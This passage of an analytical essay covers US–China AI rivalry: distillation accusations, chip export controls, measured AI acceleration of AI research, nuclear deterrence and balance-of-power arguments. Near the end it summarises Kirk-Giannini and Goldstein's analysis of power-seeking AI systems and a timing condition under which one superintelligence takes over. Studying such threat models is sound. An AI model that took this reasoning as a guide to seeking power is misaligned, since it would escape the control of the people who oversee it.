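American officials made their most detailed accusation on 8 September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies, which handle electronic intelligence, cybersecurity and federal law enforcement, said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also said distillation was the "core" of these companies' development strategy.

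The agencies also said the companies' developers avoided detection by sending requests through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid the requests' origin, and by sharing subscriptions among teams. When an American company blocked one route, the developers' software switched to another. The agencies advised American companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share information about them, and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive to make the answers less useful for training.

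The next day, China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It said that distillation was common practice and that American companies had distilled Chinese models too. It also threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) adds that the ministry accused American security agencies of serving private commercial interests. Chinese officials had been more flexible in private in July, when they told American officials they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments, according to The Straits Times.

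VOA reports that Moonshot denied distillation and attributed Kimi K3's improvement to changes in the model's design. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times covered an earlier accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

Some of the agencies' details are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But Fable 5 became public only weeks before Moonshot announced K3, so it could have influenced only the last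 part of the training.

*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that in July, after a White House official first accused Moonshot of copying Fable, researchers said there was no good evidence for it. The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, whose owner, Alibaba, faces similar accusations. The American companies also have a commercial interest in the dispute. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each reported distillation campaigns, so the campaigns probably happened on a large scale, though it is much less certain how much they helped.

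An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Chan also says distillation does not fully explain China's progress, because it can improve a model only so far and American researchers recognise the Chinese innovations as genuine. Better safeguards at the American companies now offer some evidence, as a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) says they are part of the reason Z.ai's GLM-5.5, due in November, is late. If the agencies are right about the "core", other Chinese developers should soon have similar trouble.

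### What the export controls do

American export controls are meant to slow China in two ways. Limits on chip sales reduce the compute Chinese developers can buy, and limits on chipmaking machines make it harder for China to produce its own chips. The first Trump administration stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei and kept extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines out of China. In October 2022 and October 2023, the Biden administration restricted advanced AI chips and more of the tools that make them.

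*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that some experts thought the United States was at least three years ahead when the 2022 controls began. China's lag has since fallen to months. It might have fallen further without the controls, so the narrowing doesn't show that they failed. The controls also had large holes. According to Astral Codex Ten, Chinese developers trained their best-known models mainly on American chips that they had stockpiled before the controls or smuggled in afterwards, especially through Singapore and Malaysia.

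Smuggling may have supplied a large part of China's new compute. Astral Codex Ten cites forecasts by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, but only ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If the American total is about the same in both cases, smuggled chips would make up roughly two-thirds of what China adds when smuggling continues. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which is responsible for stopping the smuggling, had only about $50 million a year for work on chips.

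Chinese companies could also rent American chips abroad without importing them. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for certain overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power. Some existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute.

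The rule won't affect every company equally. Triolo says Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. Chan told VOA that the crackdown on distillation would hurt some developers sooner because it affects post-training, and that limits on overseas compute would greatly affect pretraining for the next generation of models. Both measures arrived at about the same time, so it will be hard to tell how much of any new delay the chip rules caused.

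### The offer of Nvidia's H200

Washington loosened one control while it was tightening others. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 is a generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips but much better than the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits.

Critics feared that selling chips to China would erase most of the American lead in compute. The Institute for Progress forecast that large sales of advanced Nvidia chips would cut the American advantage in new compute to about two to one. It made these forecasts before the U.S. decision to allow H200 sales, and it assumed that China would buy the chips. In early 2026, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying them.

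China is short of compute, but it has long-term reasons to turn down American chips. Money spent on Nvidia chips does not go to Huawei, and developers who keep using Nvidia's software will find it harder to switch later. Washington can also stop the sales whenever it likes, as it did with the H20 in April 2025. China's reluctance weakens the common argument that selling chips would keep it dependent on the United States. Its government appears willing to accept less compute for a while to gain independence.

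### Do the controls preserve the lead or speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Supporters of export controls think compute is America's most important advantage and that it makes no sense to sell it to a rival. They don't believe sales would stop China from building its own chip industry. Astral Codex Ten argues that China has repeatedly bought foreign technology, learned to make it and then competed with the sellers, and would use Nvidia's chips while still developing its own. China's plans predate the controls. It founded its two largest chip manufacturers in the 1990s and 2000, and in 2014 it set a goal of leading every major part of the industry by 2030.

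Chan agrees that the controls have slowed Chinese AI but thinks they may also speed up Chinese chipmaking. Before the controls, a Chinese AI company had little reason to choose a worse domestic chip and rewrite its software to run on that chip. Now many have to, and their orders and technical feedback help Huawei and Cambricon improve. The government has also made independence from foreign suppliers a much higher priority. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, while China becomes less vulnerable to supply restrictions.

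Both effects are probably real, but they operate at different times. Losing access to Nvidia chips reduces compute immediately, whereas a new chip industry takes years to build. Astral Codex Ten predicts that China will solve its chip shortage sometime in the 2030s. If the most important advances in AI come before then, the controls will have helped the United States when it mattered most. If they come later, the controls may have helped create a rival that Washington can no longer restrict. Controls on chipmaking machines carry less of this risk than controls on chips because they slow the new industry directly, but they also encourage China to make its own machines.

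### Why a copier may never draw level

Following takes fewer resources than leading because the leader has to find out what works. The leader may try ten approaches before one succeeds, and a follower can skip the nine failures. Just knowing that a result is possible helps the follower decide where to use its limited compute. Distillation helps more, because the follower trains its model on the outputs of the leader's model and so gets some of the answers directly.

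Astral Codex Ten attributes a "fast follower" strategy to China, in which it spends about ten years catching up in chips and accepts somewhat weaker models in the meantime. The strategy relies on smuggled chips and copied technology to keep the lag manageable, and aims to get ahead by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons faster than the United States does.

But a follower can't copy a model until it exists and the follower has access to it, and collecting the model's answers and training on them takes more time. The delay is longer when a company keeps its best model private, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

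A simple model shows why the lag can settle at a fixed length. Suppose the leader improves by *g* points a month, the follower improves by *r* points a month through its own research, and copying closes a share *c* of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is *G* points, it changes by *g* − *r* − *cG* each month. It stops changing when *G* = (*g* − *r*)/*c*. Dividing by the leader's speed gives the lag in months, (1 − *r*/*g*)/*c*. These are the results for some invented values:

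| Follower's own research, compared with the leader's | Share of the gap copied each month | Eventual lag |
|---|---|---|
| Half as fast | 10% | 5 months |
| Half as fast | 5% | 10 months |
| Three-quarters as fast | 10% | 2.5 months |
| Equally fast | 10% | None |
| Half as fast | None | Keeps growing |

Better safeguards against copying can therefore double the lag without stopping the follower's progress. The follower can shorten the lag by copying more, but it catches up fully only if its own research becomes as fast as the leader's, and that probably requires much more compute than China has now. If the leader in the first row doubled its pace while the follower's own research stayed the same, the lag would grow from five months to seven and a half. If the leader stopped improving, copying alone would halve the gap in about seven months.

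## Does being ahead by some months give lasting power?

A follower that copies the leader can stay a few months behind for years. A lead that short would hardly matter with most technologies, but some people think it could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage in AI.

The argument that a lead of some months gives lasting power has four premises: AI speeds up AI research; the leader's systems therefore improve faster than the laggard's, so its lead grows; better systems give the leader military or economic dominance; and the leader uses that dominance before other states can respond. The argument needs all four to be true, which is less likely than any one of them being true. Someone who gives the first premise a 70% chance, and each later one 70% if those before it hold, should give all four together only a 24% chance.

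### AI that does AI research

More capable AI can do more AI research, which produces more capable AI. UK AISI's *Technical primer* uses "recursive self-improvement" only for a loop that runs without human help. AI companies haven't reached that point, since people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company had an "automated research intern" by September 2026, which could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. In a November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

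AI agents can complete more research tasks without making progress much faster. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is only 17% faster than Epoch's own figure of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's researchers also credited people with most of the central ideas behind the company's latest models.

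Anthropic seems to have sped up much more. In August it told the public that AI was accelerating its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, it said the figure was plausibly above two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic might already have passed its own early-warning threshold in July.

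The main finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the measured rate as 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

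The evidence for this doubling calls for caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80%. The test scores cover well-specified tasks, which are easier to automate than open-ended work. METR also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without people, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The evidence supports a doubling at one company for about a year, but a lead would compound only if the pace kept rising.

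### Why ten times the labour might only double the pace

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if the company's models improve twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

A model's capability depends on how much compute is used to train it and how efficiently the developer uses that compute. Suppose growth in compute and gains in efficiency each used to contribute one unit of progress per year, for a total of two. Doubling the total to four without faster growth in compute requires three units from efficiency, so efficiency research has to go three times as fast. If efficiency had contributed two-thirds of the original progress, that research would have to go 2.5 times as fast.

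Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling that rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the speed-up and puts the range at four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten times because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure of about 12 times, but people are poor judges of how long their work would have taken without help.

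Cotra thinks the process could compound very quickly, and that a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. Her calculation also shows that as ideas get harder to find, AI has to contribute more and more labour just to keep progress at double its old speed.

The parts of the work that AI can't do will also limit the gain. If AI makes 80% of a job 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes only 3.75 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of the code. However, METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, so these limits may only delay it.

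### What an eight-month lag is worth

If capability doubles every *D* months and the laggard is *L* months behind, the leader's systems are 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable. With an eight-month lag, they are 4 times as capable if capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every two.

| Capability doubles every | Four-month lag | Eight-month lag | Twelve-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
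| 8 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 2.8 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 2 months | 4 times | 16 times | 64 times |

If a state halves its lag from eight months to four while the leader doubles its pace, the lagging state is still behind by a factor of 4, even though journalists would report that it was catching up.

The lag may change too. A follower might do its own research half as fast as the leader and copy 10% of the gap each month. If the leader's pace then doubles while the follower's own research stays at the same speed, the lag grows from five months to seven and a half. If the leader's capability had been doubling every four months, it would go from 2.4 times the follower's to about 13 times. If the follower's research also doubles in speed, the lag stays at five months and the leader's capability is 5.7 times the follower's.

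Much depends on whether the laggard can also automate research. Its AI systems would be weaker researchers and, in China's case, would have much less compute for experiments. The leader can also keep its best research systems private, as Anthropic did with the models that its staff rated most highly. But the laggard can learn which methods work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's assessment partly on the grounds that the details could give other developers a road map.

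Copying might become harder as automation advances. A commenter on *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong argued that leaks would stop once AI systems did the sensitive work, because no human would know the important secrets. The commenter thought a head start of years would then be enough to outgrow everyone else, and that months might be. This argument assumes that AI systems keep secrets reliably and that nobody can steal the systems themselves.

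Even a 16-fold lead in capability wouldn't mean 16 times as much military power. Some tasks, such as reading a radar image correctly, have a natural limit, and being better than a rival at others may not help much.

### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

The political scientist James Fearon thinks a lagging state's catch-up would change the long run. His chapter is in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, and nobody has a reliable way to prevent this. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7% the size of the United States', yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

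Fearon says a conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction than a wrestling match. The weaker side can keep raising the risk of nuclear war, so the outcome depends heavily on who cares more about the issue. To escape this situation, a leader in AI would have to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or build an almost perfect defence.

Some people expect AI to make a disarming first strike possible. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that better sensors could locate even the quietest submarines, and that swarms of tiny drones could sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces. Submarines matter most because they are the hardest part of a nuclear force to find.

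Fearon replies that too many things would have to go right at once. If an attacker has to destroy 100 targets and has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying all of them is only 37%. To have a 95% chance of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.95% chance on each target. A missile shield facing 100 warheads has the same problem.

The calculation is less reassuring if the attempts aren't independent. A sensor that can find one submarine may be able to find them all. But the attacker would need to know that the whole operation would work, and it could never run a realistic test. The defender can add decoys, keep bombers in the air and cut its command systems off from outside networks. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, China could put missile submarines in Lake Qinghai, where enemy ships couldn't follow them.

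Missile defence also wouldn't stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. A state could also smuggle bombs into an enemy's country in advance. Fearon points out that governments can't stop drug smuggling, and that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before using them against airfields.

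A large advantage in rockets might improve the leader's chances. In a discussion for the research organisation Forethought, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson consider why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity. That capacity would help the country put interceptors in orbit, but rivals would see them going up and would probably have years to develop other ways of delivering their weapons.

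Fearon makes a strong case that an eight-month lead would not allow one nuclear power to conquer another. His case is weaker for countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally. He also accepts that the leader might win territory that its opponent doesn't consider vital, or disable an opponent's military communications for a while. Such a temporary advantage could decide a war over Taiwan without giving anybody control of the world. And a government that wrongly believes its deterrent is about to fail might still attack.

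### Armies and economies adopt technology slowly

Even if an AI system could design an excellent drone swarm in an afternoon, people would still have to build the factories, agree on the budget, train the crews and work out how to use the drones with the rest of the military. Fearon expects these decisions to cause delays, because people disagree and each organisation knows things that the others don't. He suspects that the greatest military benefits of AI will go to whichever state reorganises its defence industry best, which depends more on its government and society than on its AI models.

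The history of the tank suggests that armies can take years to learn to use a new weapon well. Britain first used tanks in battle in 1916, but Germany made the best use of them in 1940, when France and Britain together had at least as many. Germany's advantage came from how it organised and commanded its tanks. If armies also need years to learn to use AI, a state whose models are months behind has plenty of time to obtain similar ones before they decide a war. AI could shorten the delay by running factories and training simulations, but generals would also have to be persuaded to give up familiar methods.

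The leader must also be willing to use its advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it didn't use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own, and its monopoly did not lead to world domination. The comparison is imperfect because the American arsenal was small at first.

Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about economic power in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks the rise of a great power depends more on how widely it spreads general-purpose technologies than on its dominance of new industries, which is the explanation many historians give. General-purpose technologies are those that many industries can use, such as electricity or computers. Ding traces their spread largely to education and training, because a country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to local uses.

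One of Ding's cases is the period before the First World War, when Germany led in chemicals but the United States became the leading economy. He attributes this to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts through American industry. Japan's strength in consumer electronics and memory chips led many people in the 1980s to expect it to overtake the United States. It didn't, and Ding argues that American businesses made wider use of computers.

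If Ding is right, neither an eight-month lead at the frontier nor catching up with the leader's best models would do much for a country whose hospitals, factories and small businesses were slow to adopt AI. Ding has argued elsewhere that China is better at inventing technologies than at getting them widely used, which is at odds with the idea that it will win by adopting AI faster.

His theory may not apply to AI that can do an engineer's job. A shortage of trained people used to slow diffusion, but a country could make up for it by running more copies of a model. Diffusion might then take years instead of decades, and compute would matter more than universities. Laws, customers and physical equipment would still slow it down.

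### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country could become dominant without attacking anyone if its economy grew much faster than all the others. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines this possibility and describes its conclusions as tentative.

When two economies grow at the same rate, their relative size stays the same. AGI that could do physical as well as mental work might make the larger one grow faster. A country could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to spend on still more of them, so its growth rate would rise as its economy grew. Most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

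Forethought represents such growth with the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is starting output, *t* is time and *k* sets the speed. The larger economy grows faster at every moment. In the equation its output becomes infinite at a certain date, which can't happen in reality, so the equation can only describe the years before physical limits slow growth down. These are the results for two economies that start with 60 and 40 units of output:

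| Time elapsed, as a share of the time to that date | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50% | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90% | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99% | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

To outgrow the rest of the world, a leading country would need more than half of world output at the start, because the others could trade with each other and grow as a single economy. The United States has about a quarter. During the industrial revolution, Britain's output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world. A similar change would take the United States to around 70% of world output. The United States and its allies together already have more than half, so as a group they could try to outgrow China.

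Forethought thinks the strongest objection is that other countries can copy new machines by taking them apart and learning from them. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. If an American system taught a German factory to build better robots, the robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made Americans richer, and keep blocking them for years.

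A temporary economic lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that captured much of the rest would be far richer than any country that stayed on Earth. Nuclear deterrence protects a state from invasion, but it is much less clear that deterrence could stop a rival from claiming these resources, because the lagging state would have to threaten nuclear war over something that had not yet harmed it.

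### Factories and robots

China is behind in models but ahead in new power plants and industrial robots. Whether that could make up for its weaker models depends on how quickly machines can build more machines.

Forethought estimates that soon after AGI, the stock of robots, factories and other equipment would take about a year to double. At that speed, the leader's stock would grow by a factor of 2^(8/12), or about 1.6, in eight months. A laggard with more than 1.6 times as much suitable industry as the leader started with could therefore begin eight months later and still have more equipment from then on. If equipment could double every two months, the laggard would need more than 16 times as much.

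This favours China only if its factories can make everything the robots need. Advanced chips are China's weakest point, and robots can't do much without enough compute to control them. Better models might also let the leader design robots that multiply faster. Forethought thinks China could exceed half of world output if it led in AI, particularly if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-out, but doesn't claim that China could do so with weaker models.

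An industrial advantage can still outlast a lead in software. A model is a file that a rival can steal or imitate within months, while power stations and supply chains take years to copy. If AI progress slows before one country pulls away, a lagging state with stronger industry can match the leader's models while keeping that advantage. It could then become the stronger power without ever building the best model.

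### What catch-up changes if leads are decisive, and if they aren't

If a lead of months can be decisive, a lagging state has to catch up before the leader uses its advantage. Reaching the same level a year later could be useless. If capability doubles every two months, cutting the lag from eight months to two reduces the leader's advantage from a factor of 16 to a factor of 2. The lagging state also needs enough compute to run its own automated research, since a copied model would soon be out of date. Catching up in this way could stop one state from dominating the others, or change which state dominates.

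If leads aren't decisive, catching up still affects incomes, regional wars and bargaining power, but there is less risk of domination for it to reduce. Suppose, as before, that catch-up adds five percentage points to the risk of losing control of AI and three to the risk of a great-power war. If it also cuts the chance that one state entrenches its rule from 20% to 10%, the total risk falls by two points, which makes catch-up worthwhile. If that chance is only 4% without catch-up and 2% with it, the total risk rises by six points.

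The evidence that AI speeds up AI research has become much stronger in 2026, at least for one company. But the evidence is still weak that an eight-month lead would let one nuclear power rule another, because the leader would have to overcome deterrence and equip an army in that time. A leader that kept widening its lead for ten years would be a more serious threat, and it could become dominant through growth without attacking anyone. To prevent that, a lagging state would need enough compute and industry to keep growing about as fast as the leader, but it wouldn't need to match every new model within months.

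## Would a balance between rivals prevent one power from ruling the rest?

Some people would welcome China catching up in AI even though they distrust its government. They reason that a government nobody can resist will sooner or later abuse its power, and that only a rival of similar strength can resist a great power. No state has yet been strong enough to rule the world, but AI might give one state a lead that the others could never close. By this reasoning, a lagging state that caught up before that happened would protect everyone, including people who would hate to live under it.

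### The balance of power

*Grand Strategy* (2024), an explainer from the Washington think tank Defense Priorities, describes two ways for states to balance against a rival that threatens to become overwhelming. Internal balancing means building up their own strength, as China is doing with its chip industry. External balancing means forming alliances, as Western Europe and North America did against the Soviet Union.

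The best support for the theory comes from European history. The political scientist Christopher Layne describes a "seemingly ironclad rule" that has held since about 1500: when a state tried to dominate the others, the other great powers balanced against it and it lost. Napoleon's France is a well-known example. Layne also reports the view that the United States is an exception, because it is too strong for other states to balance against and benevolent enough that they don't want to.

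The theory does worse outside Europe. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) presents eight case studies from places such as ancient India, Rome and the Middle East, and concludes that much of the conventional wisdom about balancing doesn't fit them. In ancient China, rival states fought for centuries until Qin conquered the last of its rivals in 221 BCE. Alliances against a rising power are hard to hold together, because each member would rather let the others do the fighting and the rising power can offer each of them a separate peace. A lagging state that builds up its own strength doesn't have this problem, which is a reason to rely on China rather than a coalition as the counterweight.

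### Waltz and Sagan on the spread of nuclear weapons

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that war would become less likely if more countries gradually acquired nuclear weapons. Like Fearon, he pointed out that a nuclear-armed state can punish an attacker without first defeating its army. The attacker can't know how much damage it will suffer, so even a small chance of retaliation should deter it. Neither side has to match the other's arsenal, because a few hundred warheads can destroy a large country. A state that can rely on deterrence also has less reason to seize territory for protection.

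Waltz thought two great powers were safer than several. When there are only two, each depends mainly on its own strength and knows whom to watch, so there is less to misjudge. He believed that wars come most often from misjudgement.

Waltz's explanation of why technical progress didn't upset the nuclear balance is harder to apply to AI. When Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, its longer-range guns made older battleships obsolete. Missiles don't have to fight other missiles, so an old one can still destroy a city. Waltz made an exception for a breakthrough in missile defence. Some uses of AI are more like battleships. A model protecting a power grid from hackers has to beat the model attacking it, so a somewhat better attacker could make an older defender useless. A laggard a few months behind might therefore be unable to check the leader with AI alone, though it could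 still do so with nuclear weapons.

Waltz also wanted nuclear weapons to spread slowly, so that states had time to learn to live with them. By his count it took 35 years for seven countries to get them, whereas AI companies release better models every few months.

Scott Sagan replied in a later book with Waltz, also titled *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, that military organisations often behave less sensibly than Waltz expected governments to. According to Sagan, deterrence is stable only if a state with nuclear weapons doesn't attack a rival that is still building them, both sides have forces that can survive a first strike, and nobody sets off a weapon by accident or without permission. He expected armed forces to fail to meet these conditions because they follow fixed routines, protect their own interests and favour attack, especially where civilian control is weak. He treated the United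 States as a hard test of his theory because its civilian control is strong, and he reported finding the same problems there.

Sagan's requirement that forces survive a first strike would be particularly hard to meet with AI, because data centres are large and, unlike submarines, easy to find. A lagging state that relied on AI for its defence and had no nuclear weapons could lose most of its strength in a day.

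The Arms Control Wonk blog post *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate between Waltz and Sagan unfair because one disaster would prove Sagan right, while Waltz needs every nuclear rivalry to stay peaceful. The same objection applies to relying on a balance between rivals to prevent rule by a single power, since a permanent tyranny would also have to arise only once.

### Theodore Hall

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hired the physicist Theodore Hall when he was 18. He arrived at its laboratory in Los Alamos in January 1944, according to The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal*. By the end of that year, he had apparently begun helping the Soviet Union build its own bomb.

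The Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke 'Monopoly' in 1944* recounts the findings of the journalists Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel. Theodore Hall met his old Harvard roommate Saville Sax in New Mexico and gave him a written description of implosion, a new way to set off an atomic bomb. Sax took it to a Soviet officer, Sergei Kurnakov, in New York. Albright and Kunstel believe Hall passed on the idea before the better-known spies Klaus Fuchs and David Greenglass did. After the war, Hall moved to Chicago and sent the Soviet Union information about the hydrogen bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him.

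Without admitting to any particular act of spying, Hall said in 1997 that in 1944 he had been "worried about the dangers of an American monopoly" if a depression followed the war. He presumably feared that an economic crisis would bring an aggressive government to power in Washington. This is purely a balancing argument because it doesn't depend on trusting the Soviet Union.

In Kurnakov's account, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall*, Hall gave him a different reason, that only the Soviet Union "could be entrusted with such a terrible thing". If so, Hall was also arming the side he trusted. Neither version is fully reliable, because Kurnakov may have wanted to please his superiors and Hall was defending himself 53 years later.

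According to ScheerPost's *The Un-Oppenheimer* (2024), the journalist David Lindorff thinks Hall may have saved the world, because Hall and Fuchs ended the American nuclear monopoly and made mutual deterrence possible. But Soviet physicists would almost certainly have built a bomb without spies, so Hall and Fuchs probably shortened the monopoly by some years at most. Lindorff's claim therefore depends on what the United States would have done in those extra years. The restraint it showed until 1949 might not have lasted as its arsenal grew.

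The Soviet bomb may also have done harm by making Stalin more willing to risk war. North Korea invaded the South with his approval in June 1950, ten months after the first Soviet test.

Someone who leaked an AI model today for Hall's reasons would achieve less than he did, because a copied model is soon out of date, while a bomb design stays useful for decades.

### How much the Cold War proves

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a full-scale war against each other, and neither came to rule the world. Waltz credits both nuclear weapons and the fact that there were only two great powers. Both conditions began at about the same time, so the Cold War can't show how much each contributed.

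Luck may also have played a part. Suppose the chance of nuclear war was 2% in every year between the first Soviet test in 1949 and the end of the Soviet Union in 1991. The world would still have had a 43% chance of avoiding one for all 42 years. At 5% a year the chance would have been only 12%, so the record is some evidence against a risk that high. But we can't tell from it whether the balance was safe or fairly dangerous. Sagan compares the superpowers' experience to walking across thin ice. Even a small annual risk is too much over the long run. At 1% a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for two centuries is about 13%.

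In the early 1950s, the philosopher Bertrand Russell expected the century to end in either catastrophe or a single world government, unless something unforeseen happened. Neither happened, perhaps partly because nobody learned to stop long-range missiles reliably. The nuclear balance of terror lasted because weapons technology changed less than Russell had expected. If AI greatly speeds up weapons research, that technology could change faster in future.

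After 1991 the United States had no equal for many years. It fought wars that a strong rival might have deterred, such as the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but it didn't try to rule the world or stop China from growing. This record gives some support both to people who favour balancing and to people who favour American leadership. However, Russia kept its nuclear weapons, so nobody learned how the United States would behave if no country could resist it. Kaufman and colleagues note that Waltz called this period of American dominance "unnatural". China's rise fits his expectation that a balance would return, but it took decades, and a state with superintelligence might not give its rivals that much time to catch up.

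### One superintelligence or several

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future, a question they call the polarity problem. They write about AI systems that seek power for themselves, but parts of their argument also apply to states.

If each new AI system had a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values, humanity would have a 10% chance of a good outcome if one system defeated all the others. If many systems coexisted, about a tenth of them would share those values, and people could form alliances with them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a world with many systems, but they accept that constant fighting could make it worse.

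Suppose two governments would each rule half the world, and each has an independent 10% chance of ruling well. There is an 81% chance that neither rules well, an 18% chance that exactly one does and a 1% chance that both do. If a single government ruled instead, with the same 10% chance of ruling well, there would be a 10% chance that the whole world is ruled well. Having two governments is then better on average only if one well-ruled half is worth more than half as much as a wholly well-ruled world. It could be, because people might escape to the good half or its government might bargain on behalf of those who couldn't, but it could be worth less if the two halves keep threatening each other with war.

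A balance is harder to justify to someone who trusts the leader more than the laggard. If the leader has a 60% chance of ruling well and the laggard has a 20% chance, a balance looks better than rule by the leader only if a world with one good half is worth at least about 86% as much as a wholly good one.

### When catching up prevents a takeover

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also give a condition for when a leading AI system will defeat a lagging one. The leader wins if *A* < *L* + *D*, where *A* is the time the leader needs to prepare and carry out an attack, *L* is the lag, and *D* is the time the laggard needs to prepare a defence. The leader can start preparing its attack at once, but the laggard has to reach the same level before it can start preparing its defence.

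In one example, the average lag is 15 units of time, an attack takes 30 and a defence takes 3, with some uncertainty about each. The chance that one system takes over is about 0.3%. Doubling the average lag alone, to 30, raises that chance to about 75%.

These are the results for two states if a defence takes three months and the leader always attacks:

| Time to prepare an attack | Eight-month lag | Two-month lag | No lag |
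|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | One state wins | One state wins | One state wins |
| 4 months | One state wins | One state wins | Balance |
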